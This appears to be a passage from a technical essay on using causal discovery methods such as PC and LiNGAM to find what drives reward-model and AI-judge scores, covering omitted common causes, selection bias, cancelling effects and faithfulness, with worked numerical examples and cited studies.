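A developer who tested only on similar data would hardly notice the problem. Only pairs in which the two qualities conflict show how the rater weighs them, and these pairs become rarer as the correlation rises. If the differences in the two qualities between responses follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 50% at a correlation of zero and 14% at 0.9. The correlation across UltraFeedback is 0.63, so ordinary training data are close to the third row.

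This experiment tests correlated features, not confounding. A fixed formula produced every label, so there were no users with different aims. The experiment shows how a reward model can learn the wrong weights from correct labels.

The second experiment does vary confounding. It uses Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which have one part with prompts and ratings for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Other researchers had already added artificial labels to show which answer in each pair was preferred under each aim, which let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set how often a user's aim matched the type of prompt. At 50% there was no confounding, and a basic reward model was right in 60.0% of mismatched cases, such as when a user concerned with harmlessness judged answers to an ordinary request. At 100% its accuracy on those cases fell to 54.9%, not far above guessing. Its accuracy on matched cases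 rose from 60.9% to 64.1%, so the model would have seemed to improve if it had been tested only on those.

The researchers also tested a design with a separate output for each aim, and another that added a second network to predict the aim from the reward model's internal representation. Training penalised representations that made this prediction easy. When aim and prompt type matched in 80% of the training data, this adversarial design was right in 61.3% of mismatched cases, compared with 56.7% for the basic model. When they always matched, the training data contained no mismatched cases to learn from, and all three designs scored below 55%, with the basic one marginally the best.

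All three designs received the user's aim as an input. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that developers usually cannot observe aims, so the problem is probably harder in practice.

In a causal graph of scores, users' aims matter indirectly, as impressions do, because an ordinary reward model doesn't take the user's aim as an input. If people who wrote provocative prompts also preferred refusals, the model may have learned to reward refusals whenever a prompt looks provocative. The type of prompt is then a cause of the score, and an analyst who records only features of the responses will leave it out.

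### Content that nobody extracted

Even a long list of features can miss much of what matters. The 87 attributes in *JudgeProfile* predicted about 82% of a judge's overall choices. The rest could come from missing attributes, from attributes that combine in ways a weighted sum cannot capture, or from inconsistent judging. Cao and colleagues also found that when two judges agreed on every attribute they could be compared on, with at least 20 such attributes, the judges still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. This is weaker evidence of missing attributes, because the judges may have had different priorities.

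*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports how well judges' ratings on a rubric's criteria explain their overall verdicts. Even with squared terms and interactions included, the ratings explained 74% of the variance for GPT-4o-mini but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. A graph of DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts that included only the rubric's criteria would omit most of what determined them.

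Correctness is easy to omit because checking it takes expertise. Omitting it can bias the estimated effect of a measured feature if whatever made the response correct also changed that feature. For example, a capable writer may get the answer right and also explain it at length. The analyst could block this path by recording either the writer's ability or the response's correctness.

Subtracting each prompt's average score removes only the effects of topic that are the same for every response. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that prompts rarely have such uniform effects. In their example, the best level of conciseness is higher for a summary than for creative writing. Making a response more concise could raise its score on one task and lower it on the other, so the analyst also needs to record the task.

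The writer's identity can be a proxy for many features of an answer. Rao and Callison-Burch used LFQA, a set of human-rated answers to questions from a Reddit forum. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched the human label 68.1% of the time. None of the AI judges was significantly more accurate, even though they read the answers. ChatGPT's answers probably differ from Reddit users' answers in length, tone and accuracy, so any one of these could appear to drive the ratings if the analyst left out the others.

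Authorship can also affect a reward model's score, though only through the text. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour responses from the language model they were built on, or from its family, whichever preference data they were trained on. If that family also writes longer responses, length will be associated with the score even if the reward model responds only to familiar phrasing. Using responses from only one language model avoids this, but the results may not apply to responses from others.

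### Asking the judge

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users to explain their choices to help developers find the features that matter. People may be able to explain their choices, but Huo, Mehta and colleagues found in *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) that AI judges of speech often fail to mention what changed their verdicts. They tested six judges, five of which could compare two clips, by altering one property of a recording at a time.

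The judges preferred a clip made six decibels louder, with nothing else changed, 57.8% of the time on average, counting ties as half. People also preferred the louder clip, 61.2% of the time, although a louder copy of the same recording is not better speech. The judges differed more from people when one clip expressed the same meaning in richer wording, preferring it 71% of the time, compared with 55% for people. Duration alone did not explain this, because padding the plainer clip with silence or repeating its words did not make it win.

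Huo and colleagues searched the judges' explanations for words related to each change and rarely found them. One judge, UniSRM, never used direct words for loudness such as "loud" or "quiet". Words for added silence or richer content appeared in at most a few percent of explanations. Repetition came up more often, and four judges mentioned it in 6% to 28% of cases. Otherwise the explanations used general terms such as naturalness, prosody and clarity. A word search can miss indirect references, and it does not show what a model represents internally. But an analyst who reads the explanations to decide which features to measure has the same limited evidence.

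Which causes are visible also depends on whether a judge scores clips separately or compares them. SQ-LLM, another of the judges, gave the louder and quieter clips identical scores when it scored them separately, but chose the louder one in direct comparisons. Adding a second of silence to each end of a clip barely changed UniSRM's separate scores, but the padded clip won only 6.9% of comparisons. Preference data usually consist of comparisons, while a causal graph of a reward model uses separate scores, so a cause that strongly affects the ratings may be hard to find in the scores.

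An analyst who took features from the judges' explanations, or from a transcript, would leave out volume. That would be harmless in this experiment, because the researchers set the volume independently of everything else. But if the clips came from several speech systems, and one of them produced both louder audio and richer sentences, some of the volume's effect would appear in the graph as an effect of the wording.

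## What does the graph show when a common cause is missing?

A missing common cause usually leaves an ordinary-looking arrow in the graph. When the relations are linear, a short formula gives that arrow's strength.

### The omitted-variable bias formula

Suppose the score R depends on length L and on an unmeasured variable U:

R = βL + γU + e

The noise e is uncorrelated with L and U. An analyst who has not measured U can only regress R on L. To see what that regression returns, split U into a part that length predicts and a remainder v that is uncorrelated with length:

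U = δL + v

Here δ is the slope from a regression of U on L. Substituting this into the first equation gives

R = (β + γδ)L + (γv + e)

The second bracket is uncorrelated with L, so the regression returns β + γδ, while the true effect is β. The difference, γδ, is the omitted-variable bias. According to *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022), statisticians call this result Cochran's formula, and it comes from a 1938 paper.

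The bias is zero if U has no effect on the score or is uncorrelated with length. An analyst who has reason to think that either link is weak can use a formula for the bias to conclude that the slope is close to the true effect, as *Multiple Regression Analysis of Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) points out. *The sensitivity of linear regression coefficients' confidence limits* (2009) finds that the omitted cause's link to the feature matters more to the bias than its link to the outcome, although regression analyses report the link to the feature less often.

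If the analyst has measured other features and subtracts their influence from L, U and R, the same formula holds. *Long Story Short* (2021) uses this step to extend the formula beyond linear models. It also notes that the more of the outcome the measured features explain, the smaller the possible bias. This is another reason to report, along with a list of drivers, how much of the variance in the scores they explain.

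### Length and substance

An invented example shows how convincing a false edge can be. Let U be substance, meaning how much correct and relevant content a response has. Writers with more to say write longer responses, and the reward model rewards substance but not length:

L = 0.8U + noise
R = 0.7U + noise

All three variables have a variance of 1, and the two noise terms are independent. Padding a response would not change its score, so β is zero. The formula gives a slope of 0 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

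With 1,000 responses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.51 to 0.61. More data would narrow the interval but would not correct the estimate. PC finds a correlation of 0.56 between length and score and has no other variable to hold fixed, so it keeps the edge between them, which can only point from length to score. Subtracting each prompt's average does not help if substance varies among responses to the same prompt. A developer who saw this graph might well add a length penalty, which would penalize the most substantial responses most.

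### Measuring the common cause badly

Suppose the analyst suspects this and has a language model rate each response for substance. The rating P has a correlation of 0.9 with true substance, and its errors are independent of everything else. It then has a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with length and 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 with the score. When the analyst regresses the score on both length and the rating, the coefficient for length is

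(0.56 − 0.63 × 0.72) / (1 − 0.72²) = 0.22

Controlling for the rating removes only about three-fifths of the false effect. Among responses with the same rating, the longer ones still tend to have more substance, because the rating is sometimes wrong. The partial correlation between length and score is 0.197. With 1,000 responses, that gives a Fisher z statistic of about 6.3. The threshold at the 5% level is 1.96, so PC keeps the edge between length and score.

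The table shows how the false edge depends on the quality of the rating. The last column gives the number of responses that PC needs for an 80% chance of finding the edge.

| Correlation of rating with substance | Length coefficient | Partial correlation | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rating | 0.56 | 0.56 | 23 |
| 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 49 |
| 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 201 |
| 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 620 |
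| 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.03 | about 12,200 |

Measuring the common cause imperfectly therefore shrinks the false edge but doesn't remove it. Even at 0.99, the edge would reappear in a large enough sample, although its coefficient would be too small to mislead anyone who checked it.

If raters' errors are independent, averaging nine raters as good as the first would raise the correlation to about 0.99 and lower the coefficient to 0.04. But Kohli's nine AI judges provided only as much information as 2.2 independent ones. If annotation errors overlap as much as those judges' verdict errors did, averaging nine raters would raise the correlation to only 0.95 and lower the coefficient to only 0.13.

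The rating has a coefficient of 0.47. PC draws edges between length, rating and score, but none of the three edges is a real effect, because substance is the common cause of all three variables. An arrow from the rating to the score is at least a reasonable proxy for the effect of substance, but an arrow from length to the score is not.

### When the sign is wrong

Now suppose that one more unit of length lowers the reward model's score by 0.2, while one more unit of substance still raises it by 0.7. If substance is missing from the data, the regression gives length a coefficient of −0.2 + 0.56 = +0.36. The graph then shows length raising the score, although padding a response actually lowers it.

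Adding the 0.9 rating makes the coefficient +0.02. With 1,000 responses, PC would almost certainly remove the edge, and the analyst would conclude that length has no effect. The coefficient has the right sign only with a better rating. It is −0.07 if the rating's correlation with substance is 0.95, and −0.17 if it is 0.99. Three analysts with the same responses and the same reward model could report that length raises the reward, has no effect on it or lowers it, depending on how well they measured substance.

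### What PC does

PC usually keeps a false edge between two variables that share a hidden cause, and the damage can spread to features that do not share it. Return to the case in which length has no effect on the score, and suppose that worked examples make responses longer but have nothing to do with substance or the score:

L = 0.8U + 0.5 × examples + noise

Examples and score are uncorrelated, so PC correctly leaves them unconnected. It connects length to both and infers that length is a collider, which implies an arrow from score to length. That arrow is impossible, so it is a useful warning. If the analyst has forbidden it in advance, PC draws length → score as before.

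A regression on both features does worse, giving length a coefficient of 0.75 and examples a coefficient of −0.37, which wrongly suggests that worked examples lower the score. The coefficient for examples is negative because, among responses of equal length, those with more examples tend to have less substance, since the examples account for some of the length. PC and regression agree about the direct causes of the score under causal sufficiency, but here they disagree, and recording an additional feature has made the estimate for length worse. Kaltenpoth (2024) notes more generally in *Don't Confound Yourself* that without the causal graph an analyst cannot tell whether controlling for a variable will correct an estimate or bias it.

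Hidden causes can also produce wrong arrows between features. Suppose worked examples lengthen responses, and some writers habitually write long responses full of bullet lists, but the data don't record who wrote each response. Examples are unrelated to lists, but both are associated with length, so PC again infers a collider and draws an arrow from lists to length. This arrow is wrong because the writer's habits cause both the lists and the length. If the reward model rewards length, the graph will show lists raising the score indirectly, through length.

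### What LiNGAM does

When two variables share a hidden cause, neither direction gives the independent residual that LiNGAM looks for. In the length example, regressing the score on length leaves the residual

0.252U + score noise − 0.56 × length noise

Length also contains U and the length noise. Their contributions cancel in the correlation, which is zero, but not in the full distribution unless everything is Gaussian. The reverse regression fails in the same way. Maeda and Shimizu (2020), in *Causal discovery of linear non-Gaussian acyclic models*, prove this for any linear pair with a hidden common cause and non-Gaussian noise, whether or not one variable also affects the other.

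The basic algorithm still returns an answer, because it picks the variable that is *most* independent of its residuals, even if the two are strongly dependent. Putting the score last prevents impossible arrows out of the score, but it doesn't correct the order of the features or prevent false arrows into the score. After ordering the variables, LiNGAM usually removes weak edges with the adaptive lasso, a form of regression that shrinks small coefficients to zero, as *Consistent DAG Selection for Bayesian Causal Discovery under Model Misspecification* (2025) describes. This step would not remove an edge with a coefficient of 0.56.

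The original version of LiNGAM has the same weakness. It recovers the noise terms by independent component analysis, which cannot be used when there are hidden common causes (Xu, Hyvärinen and Magliacane, 2026, *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding*).

### Error rates in simulations

Researchers measure how often this happens by generating data from a known graph, hiding some variables and comparing the inferred graph with the true one. None of the following simulations involves a reward model.

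Tashiro, Shimizu and colleagues (2013), in *ParceLiNGAM*, tested networks of 5, 10 and 15 variables with hidden common causes. DirectLiNGAM, the regression-based version of LiNGAM, put 12% to 41% of pairs in the wrong causal order, and the original LiNGAM got 20% to 42% wrong. Guessing would get half wrong. More data helped only sometimes. On the 10-variable network, increasing the sample from 500 to 1,500 cut DirectLiNGAM's error from 41% to 27%, but the original LiNGAM's error rose from 38% to 42%.

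Tashiro and colleagues also used simulated brain scans with one region left out. Both versions then got about half the orders wrong, no better than guessing. The hidden region may not be the only reason, since the scans were time series and came from a more complicated model. ParceLiNGAM, the researchers' own method, allows for hidden causes but still got 40% to 46% of the orders wrong.

*Bayesian Causal Discovery with Cycles and Latent Confounders* (Jin, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly where the false edges appear. In its first scenario, five variables had four true arrows between them, and two hidden variables each affected a pair of the five. The researchers generated 50 datasets at each sample size and ran LiNG-D, a relative of LiNGAM that allows cycles but not hidden causes. LiNG-D found every true arrow but never recovered the exact graph. Of the arrows it drew, 49% were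 false with 1,000 observations and 43% with 5,000.

At the largest sample size, the graph LiNG-D produced most often showed one hidden cause as a single arrow and the other as a loop of two arrows. These three arrows are false and the other four are true, so 43% of the graph's arrows are false.

Methods that allow for hidden causes reduced the problem but did not solve it. Two existing methods of this kind recovered the exact graph in 6 and 7 of the 50 largest datasets, and 22% and 27% of their arrows were false. One of them, Maeda and Shimizu's RCD, detected one hidden cause but reported the other as a direct effect. Jin and colleagues' own method recovered the exact graph in all 50, but the data met its assumptions, including Gaussian hidden causes and non-Gaussian noise.

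Two other studies compared methods with and without hidden causes. *Robust causal structure learning with some hidden variables* (2017) found that several methods performed about equally well without hidden variables. When there were hidden variables, the only method that modelled them was significantly better at finding which variables to connect, but the test used a design that suited it, with each hidden variable affecting 70% of the measured ones. *Identification of Causal Direction under an Arbitrary Number of Latent Confounders* (2025) tested additive noise models, which extend LiNGAM's reasoning to curved relations, on pairs of variables. These models were substantially less accurate at identifying the direction of a real effect when the pair shared one hidden cause.

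Montagna, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching*, ran 11 methods on more than 60,000 synthetic datasets. On densely connected graphs of 20 variables, PC did worse than a random baseline with or without hidden causes, so its poor results there can't be attributed to hidden causes alone. It beat the baseline on smaller, sparser graphs. This suggests that an analyst with many interrelated features has reason to distrust PC even when no common cause is missing.

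Montagna and colleagues also found that some newer methods, which use the gradient of the data's log-density, could still put the variables in a reliable causal order despite hidden causes. It was still hard to tell which edges were real, because statistical tests do not distinguish real from spurious associations. For a reward model, the order is less useful than the edges, because the analyst already knows that the score comes last and wants to know which edges into it are real.

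LiNGAM does not always fail badly when a common cause is missing. In one of four settings with hidden causes that Xu and colleagues tested, DirectLiNGAM was competitive with their own methods at finding arrows. Their main comparison mostly used Gaussian noise, which LiNGAM is not designed for, so it may understate how well LiNGAM can do. On survey data from 1,380 people, Maeda and Shimizu found that LiNGAM and RCD each got four of five arrows right, judged against what sociologists believe. Five arrows are too few to say much about either method.

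### What the simulations leave out

These error rates depend on which hidden causes the researchers chose to simulate. Sun, Markham and colleagues argue in *Addressing pitfalls in implicit unobserved confounding synthesis* (2025) that common ways of simulating hidden causes cover too few cases.

Many simulations draw correlated noise terms for the measured variables instead of generating the hidden variables. This requires a valid covariance matrix. A common way to guarantee one is to set the variance of each noise term to one plus the sum of the absolute values of its covariances with the others. Each variable then has more noise of its own than it shares with all the others combined.

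This excludes strong causes that affect many variables. If a hidden cause affects k variables equally, the correlation between their noise terms must be below 1/(k − 1), which is 0.5 for three variables and 0.11 for ten. In the example above, length, rating and score have no effects on one another but have correlations of 0.56, 0.63 and 0.72, so a simulation of this kind could not produce those correlations. The limit for five variables is 0.25, just below the average halo correlation of 0.26 that Sunkavalli found between five essay competencies. These simulations therefore tend to miss hidden causes such as a rater's general impression, which may affect every annotation.

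Sun and colleagues also object that some simulations add a hidden common cause only between variables that do not affect each other, even indirectly. Such simulations would never include the reversed-sign example, in which length lowers the score and also shares a cause with it.

A third restriction is that hidden causes usually have no causes of their own, which is unrealistic for responses. Worked examples might make a response clearer, and clarity might then affect both its length and its score. Clarity would be a hidden common cause that depends on a measured feature, the use of worked examples. The simulations by Jin and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues both exclude this case, although both allow a hidden cause shared by variables that affect each other.

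Sun and colleagues propose generating a complete graph first and then hiding some of its variables, regardless of their position. It is unclear whether this would raise or lower published error rates. Stronger hidden causes should produce more false edges, but they may also be easier for some methods to detect. Until someone reruns the comparisons, neither the 43% nor the 12% to 41% is a reliable estimate for reward models.

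### Filtered responses

Discarding responses can also create a false edge. Suppose accuracy raises the score by 0.7 and length is unrelated to both. If all responses are kept, an analyst who leaves accuracy out of the graph still correctly finds no edge between length and score.

Suppose a quality filter has already selected the better half of the responses, giving equal weight to length and accuracy. Long responses can pass this filter with more mistakes than short ones. If length and accuracy are normally distributed, their correlation among the remaining responses is −0.47. Regressing the score on length then gives a coefficient of −0.33, so the reward model seems to penalize length. If the filter keeps only the best tenth, the coefficient is −0.50.

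Passing the filter is a collider, and using only the responses that passed holds it fixed. This is the same mistake as analysing only high-scoring responses, but it is easier to overlook because someone else may have applied the filter long before the reward model existed. Causal discovery methods often assume there is no selection bias. Xu and colleagues, for example, allow for hidden common causes but state that they do not consider selection bias. Kaltenpoth describes a similar problem in medicine, where strict trial entry criteria can produce results that do not apply to other patients.

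A filter can also weaken a false edge. In the length-and-substance example, keeping only the more substantial half of the responses would reduce the false edge from 0.56 to 0.34, because substance would vary less among them. The effect depends on which properties the filter used, so an analyst who cannot get the unfiltered responses should at least identify and measure those properties. In the example with accuracy, controlling for accuracy removes the false edge.

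## When does a real cause disappear from the graph?

A real cause can disappear from the graph when faithfulness fails, because a feature that affects the score may then be independent of it in the data. Leaving out a common cause usually adds a false arrow instead.

### Effects that cancel

Suppose a reward model rewards thoroughness but penalizes length. In standard deviations, one more unit of length raises thoroughness by 0.5, one more unit of thoroughness raises the score by 0.6, and one more unit of length directly lowers the score by 0.30:

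T = 0.5L + noise
R = 0.6T − 0.30L + noise

The total effect of length on the score is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.30 = 0. Length and score are therefore uncorrelated, and PC deletes the edge between them in its first round of tests. Among equally thorough responses, length and score have a partial correlation of −0.29, and 92 responses would give an 80% chance of detecting it. But PC never tests for this partial correlation, because it never retests an edge it has deleted.

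The rest of the graph is also wrong. PC infers that thoroughness is a collider, which implies an arrow from score to thoroughness. If the analyst has forbidden that arrow, the graph shows thoroughness as the only cause of the score, with a coefficient of 0.45 instead of 0.60. The path from length through thoroughness then implies that one more unit of length raises the score by 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225, but the actual average effect is zero.

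The impossible arrow is an ambiguous warning. A hidden common cause that raises thoroughness by 0.75 and the score by 0.6 would produce the same three correlations even if neither length nor thoroughness affected the score. If the data are Gaussian, no test on these three variables can distinguish such a hidden cause from effects that cancel. Either way, a regression of the score on both features returns −0.30 for length and 0.60 for thoroughness, but those numbers are correct only if the effects cancel.

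The cancellation depends on how much thoroughness increases with length. If a new system pads its answers without making them more thorough, each extra unit of length lowers the score by 0.30. If thoroughness increases by 0.25 per unit of length instead of 0.5, each extra unit lowers the score by 0.15. A developer who had concluded from the first graph that length doesn't matter would not expect either result. Training a language model against the reward model could cause this kind of shift, because it changes how the responses are written.

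Researchers disagree about how often to expect cancellation. The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has zero probability if the strengths of the effects come from any smooth distribution. *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (2023) calls such cases very rare. But some systems produce cancellation by design. In Zhang and Spirtes's example, from *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, turning on the furnace now has no effect on the temperature much later because a thermostat compensates. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) make the same point about genes that stabilise each other's expression in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*. A reward model with a length penalty tuned to remove the advantage of long answers would be another example.

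### Features that matter only in combination

A feature can also raise the scores of some responses and lower the scores of others. Zhang and Spirtes adapt an example from Pearl in which two people each flip a fair coin. A bell rings with probability 0.2 if the coins match and 0.8 if they differ. Whichever way either coin lands, the bell rings half the time, so neither coin on its own is correlated with the bell.

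A reward model that rewards responses whose tone matches the prompt's has the same structure. If half of the prompts and half of the responses are formal, independently of each other, then the formality of a response is unrelated to its score overall, and PC deletes the edge between them. An ordinary regression also misses the effect unless the analyst includes the product of the two features. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) proposes an assumption under which a cause may be uninformative on its own as long as it is informative together with one other variable.

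### Features that determine each other

Suppose a reward model rewards length, and the analyst records how many words and how many tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) each response contains. If each count were an exact function of the other, responses with the same number of words would also have the same number of tokens. The token count would then add no information about the score once the word count was known, and vice versa. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) explains that PC deletes both edges in such a case, here the ones between each count and the score. Length then disappears from the graph even if it is the main cause of the score. A test based on partial correlations would divide zero by zero, so the program might instead stop or return an arbitrary number.

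Near-determinism is more common and harder to notice. Suppose word count and sentence count have a correlation of 0.98, and only word count affects the score, with a coefficient of 0.30. The partial correlation between word count and score given sentence count is then 0.06. PC would need about 2,000 responses for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 500 responses, PC would delete the edges between the score and both counts about 70% of the time, although each count alone is clearly correlated with the score.

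Including both a total and its parts causes a similar problem. The word counts of an explanation and its code add up to the total word count, so any two of these counts determine the third. If the explanation and code counts both affect the score, PC may delete the edge from either count to the score, depending on the order in which it tests them.

An analyst can often keep a real cause from disappearing by treating overlapping features as one variable. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) notes that faithfulness can fail among the components of a group and still hold between groups. For example, the analyst could group word, token and sentence counts as "length" and test whether the group as a whole predicts the score. The test would not show which count matters, but if the counts are nearly interchangeable, the data contain little information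 about that.

The score can also be the deterministic variable if the feature set is complete. If length and thoroughness determined the score through a linear formula, length could not vary among responses with the same score and thoroughness. A test of whether worked examples affect length, holding score and thoroughness fixed, would find no relation even if examples do make responses longer. The analyst can prevent this by never holding the score fixed when testing two features, which is safe because the score causes neither of them. With only a few features the problem is small, because omitted causes leave plenty of variation in the score that the features don't explain.

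Several programs handle deterministic relations directly. Tetrad's *PCD* is a version of PC for data in which some variables are sums, ratios or duplicates of others, with safeguards to keep these relations from distorting the edges. *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, 2024) presents DGES, which is based on greedy equivalence search (GES). GES compares whole graphs by how well they fit the data and how few arrows they need. According to the software library causal-learn's documentation, *DGES*, the standard measure of fit breaks down when one variable is an exact function of others, because no variation is left unexplained. DGES first uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix to find the smallest sets of variables with such a relation, then takes these clusters into account in its search. MBZUAI's *Bridging probability and determinism with causal discovery*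 reports that, in medical data, DGES grouped height, weight and body mass index into a cluster and kept their links to other variables, which other methods lost.

*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews older approaches, such as removing the deterministic variables or adding tests to detect them, and notes that these approaches do not account for hidden common causes. For a reward model, merging features is probably simpler, because the analyst usually knows which ones overlap by definition.

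### Near-cancellation and sample size

Effects that nearly cancel can also mislead an algorithm. If the direct effect of length in the first example were −0.27 instead of −0.30, length and score would have a correlation of 0.03, and PC would need about 8,700 responses for an 80% chance of detecting it. The closer the effects came to cancelling, the more responses PC would need.

Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, proved that no sample size guarantees a reliable test for a causal effect in general. A test is pointwise consistent if, for each possible distribution, its probability of error goes to zero as the sample grows, but the sample size needed may depend on the distribution, which the analyst does not know. A test is uniformly consistent if one sample size is enough for every distribution, apart from effects too small to matter. Robins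 and colleagues studied a cause that precedes its effect and may share a hidden common cause with it. Assuming faithfulness, they showed that a pointwise consistent test for the absence of an effect exists but a uniformly consistent one does not.

In one of their examples, restated in terms of length and score, one more unit of length raises the score by 0.72, while a hidden cause raises length by 0.9 and lowers the score by 0.8. The correlation is 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, so a hidden common cause can mask a large effect as well as create the appearance of one. Faithfulness rules out this exact cancellation. But if the hidden cause lowers the score by 0.79 instead, the correlation is 0.009 and faithfulness holds, though an analyst would need about 97,000 responses for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. However many responses the analyst has, there is a value closer to 0.8 for which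 they would be too few.

Uniformly consistent tests exist if the analyst measures the common cause and it has a limited number of values, or if an experimenter assigns the cause at random. When the order of the variables is unknown, however, the problem can arise even without hidden causes. For a reward model, this affects arrows between features more than arrows into the score, because the score always comes last in the order.

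Robins and colleagues acknowledge that their result describes the worst case. The misleading distributions become rarer as the sample grows, so a Bayesian with a fixed, smooth prior would eventually reach the right answer. But if the analyst considers the absence of hidden causes very unlikely relative to the sample size, a Bayesian test may never reach a decision.

One way to restore uniform consistency is to exclude near-cancellation. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) does this by requiring every correlation or partial correlation that the graph does not force to be zero to exceed some threshold λ. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, calculated how often this stronger assumption fails in linear Gaussian models whose coefficients are drawn evenly from −1 to 1. They proved lower bounds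 for three kinds of graph. With ten variables, the assumption fails in at least these shares of models:

| Graph | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, with one path between any two variables | 61% | 9% | 1% |
| Ring, if arrow directions are ignored | 99% | 37% | 4% |
| One cause acting through eight mediators on one effect | almost 100% | over 99.9% | 64% |

When a feature affects the score through more paths, there are more ways for the effects to cancel. A feature such as length may affect the score through repetition, clarity, thoroughness and other features, so it resembles the case in the last row. In simulations of random graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours each, the assumption failed nearly always for λ = 0.1, about 90% of the time for 0.01 and about 70% for 0.001. Detecting a correlation of 0.01 takes about 78,000 responses, and detecting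 one of 0.001 takes nearly 8 million. Collecting more scores would not solve the problem, even though it costs little.

A model counts as a failure if even one of its many correlations is too weak, so these figures don't show that PC loses most true causes of a score. Some correlations are weak because an arrow has a coefficient too small to matter. Excluding small coefficients reduced the failure rate a lot in trees but hardly at all in the graphs with many mediators, where large effects can still cancel.

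Uhler and colleagues also point out that the problem disappears if the order of the variables is known, since the analyst can then test each arrow while holding the earlier variables fixed. The score's place in this order is known, so regressing it on all the measured features does not require faithfulness, although it still requires the other assumptions, such as causal sufficiency. An analyst should therefore run this regression as well as PC. If a feature has a clear coefficient in the regression but no edge to the score in PC's graph, either effects are cancelling or a common cause is missing.

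### Testing part of the assumption

The 2026 survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* still lists faithfulness among the standard assumptions of methods like PC. Zhang and Spirtes show that an analyst can test part of this assumption. They distinguish two parts that PC needs. Adjacency-faithfulness means that two variables joined by an arrow remain dependent no matter which other variables are held fixed. Orientation-faithfulness means that the independences correctly show which variables are colliders. If adjacency-faithfulness holds and no common cause is missing, an analyst can detect any failure of orientation-faithfulness from the data.

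In a variant of the first example, length lowers the score only by adding repetition, which the analyst measures. Each unit of length adds 0.5 units of repetition, and each unit of repetition lowers the score by 0.6. The two paths still cancel, so length and score are uncorrelated. They are also independent when thoroughness and repetition are both held fixed. The first result suggests that thoroughness is a collider, and the second suggests that it is not. PC stops after finding the first independence. *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang, 2012) introduced conservative PC, which checks both and leaves the direction open if they conflict. In simulations, conservative PC was almost as fast as PC and significantly more accurate, even when faithfulness held, because it also guards against near-failures of faithfulness.

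Measuring repetition helps because length then has no direct arrow to the score. Zhang and Spirtes prove that if no common causes are missing and the graph has no superfluous arrows, a failure can be undetectable only if effects cancel within a triangle of three directly connected variables. Length, thoroughness and score form such a triangle in the original example. The data alone cannot reveal this cancellation, because an arrow from score to thoroughness would explain them equally well. But the analyst knows that a reward model's score cannot affect thoroughness, so even this failure is detectable if no common cause is missing.

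Later work builds on these weaker assumptions. Zhalama, Zhang and Mayer combine parts of PC and GES to tolerate failures of both adjacency- and orientation-faithfulness. In *ASP-based Discovery of Semi-Markovian Causal Models under Weaker Assumptions* (2019), Zhalama, Zhang and colleagues extend the approach to models with latent variables. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2015) obtains uniform consistency under an assumption weaker than strong faithfulness. The tradeoff, according to Uhler and colleagues, is that the method sometimes returns "undecidable".

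### Replacing independence tests with interventions

Mazaheri and colleagues go further and use interventions to decide whether an arrow exists. They assume that intervening on a variable changes each direct effect that the variable reaches by only one path, which they call intervention-immediacy faithfulness. The assumption excludes direct effects reached by several paths because the influences along those paths may cancel.

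In the first example, the method would work as follows:

1. Change length. Thoroughness changes but the score does not.
2. Change thoroughness. The score changes, so length must be at least an indirect cause of the score, and the method adds a provisional arrow between them.
3. Fix thoroughness by intervention and change length again. Only the direct path remains, the score falls by 0.30 per unit, and the method keeps the arrow.

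In a linear model, the strong version of this assumption requires only that no arrow's coefficient be smaller than λ. The share of models that violate it is at most λ times the number of arrows, so with three arrows and λ = 0.01, it is at most 3%.

Mazaheri and colleagues simulated 30 graphs of ten variables with about 25 edges each. When interventions shifted a variable by ten standard deviations and could fix any number of variables at once, the new method got about four edges wrong on average. On graphs with cancelling paths, it recovered most of the structure, while two methods that rely on independence tests got about 15 to 19 edges wrong. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it could choose interventions that the others did not receive. With shifts of only one standard deviation, it had no clear advantage.

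The method also assumes there are no hidden common causes, and it requires interventions that completely override a variable's usual causes. For a reward model, that means changing a response's length while holding its thoroughness fixed, which is harder than switching off a gene.

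## Can the data show that a cause is missing?

The data can sometimes show that a cause is missing, but length and score alone never can. A correlation of 0.56 between them is equally consistent with a reward model that rewards length and one that ignores length and rewards substance. Spirtes, Meek and Richardson (2013), in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*, show that if hidden variables may exist, infinitely many graphs are compatible with two associated variables, and many of those graphs have no arrow between the two. Searching for a hidden variable that would explain the association doesn't help, because one always exists. Kaltenpoth and Vreeken point out in *We Are Not Your Real Parents* (2019) that an exact copy of length would explain it. An analyst therefore needs more variables or stronger assumptions.

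### The marks in FCI's output

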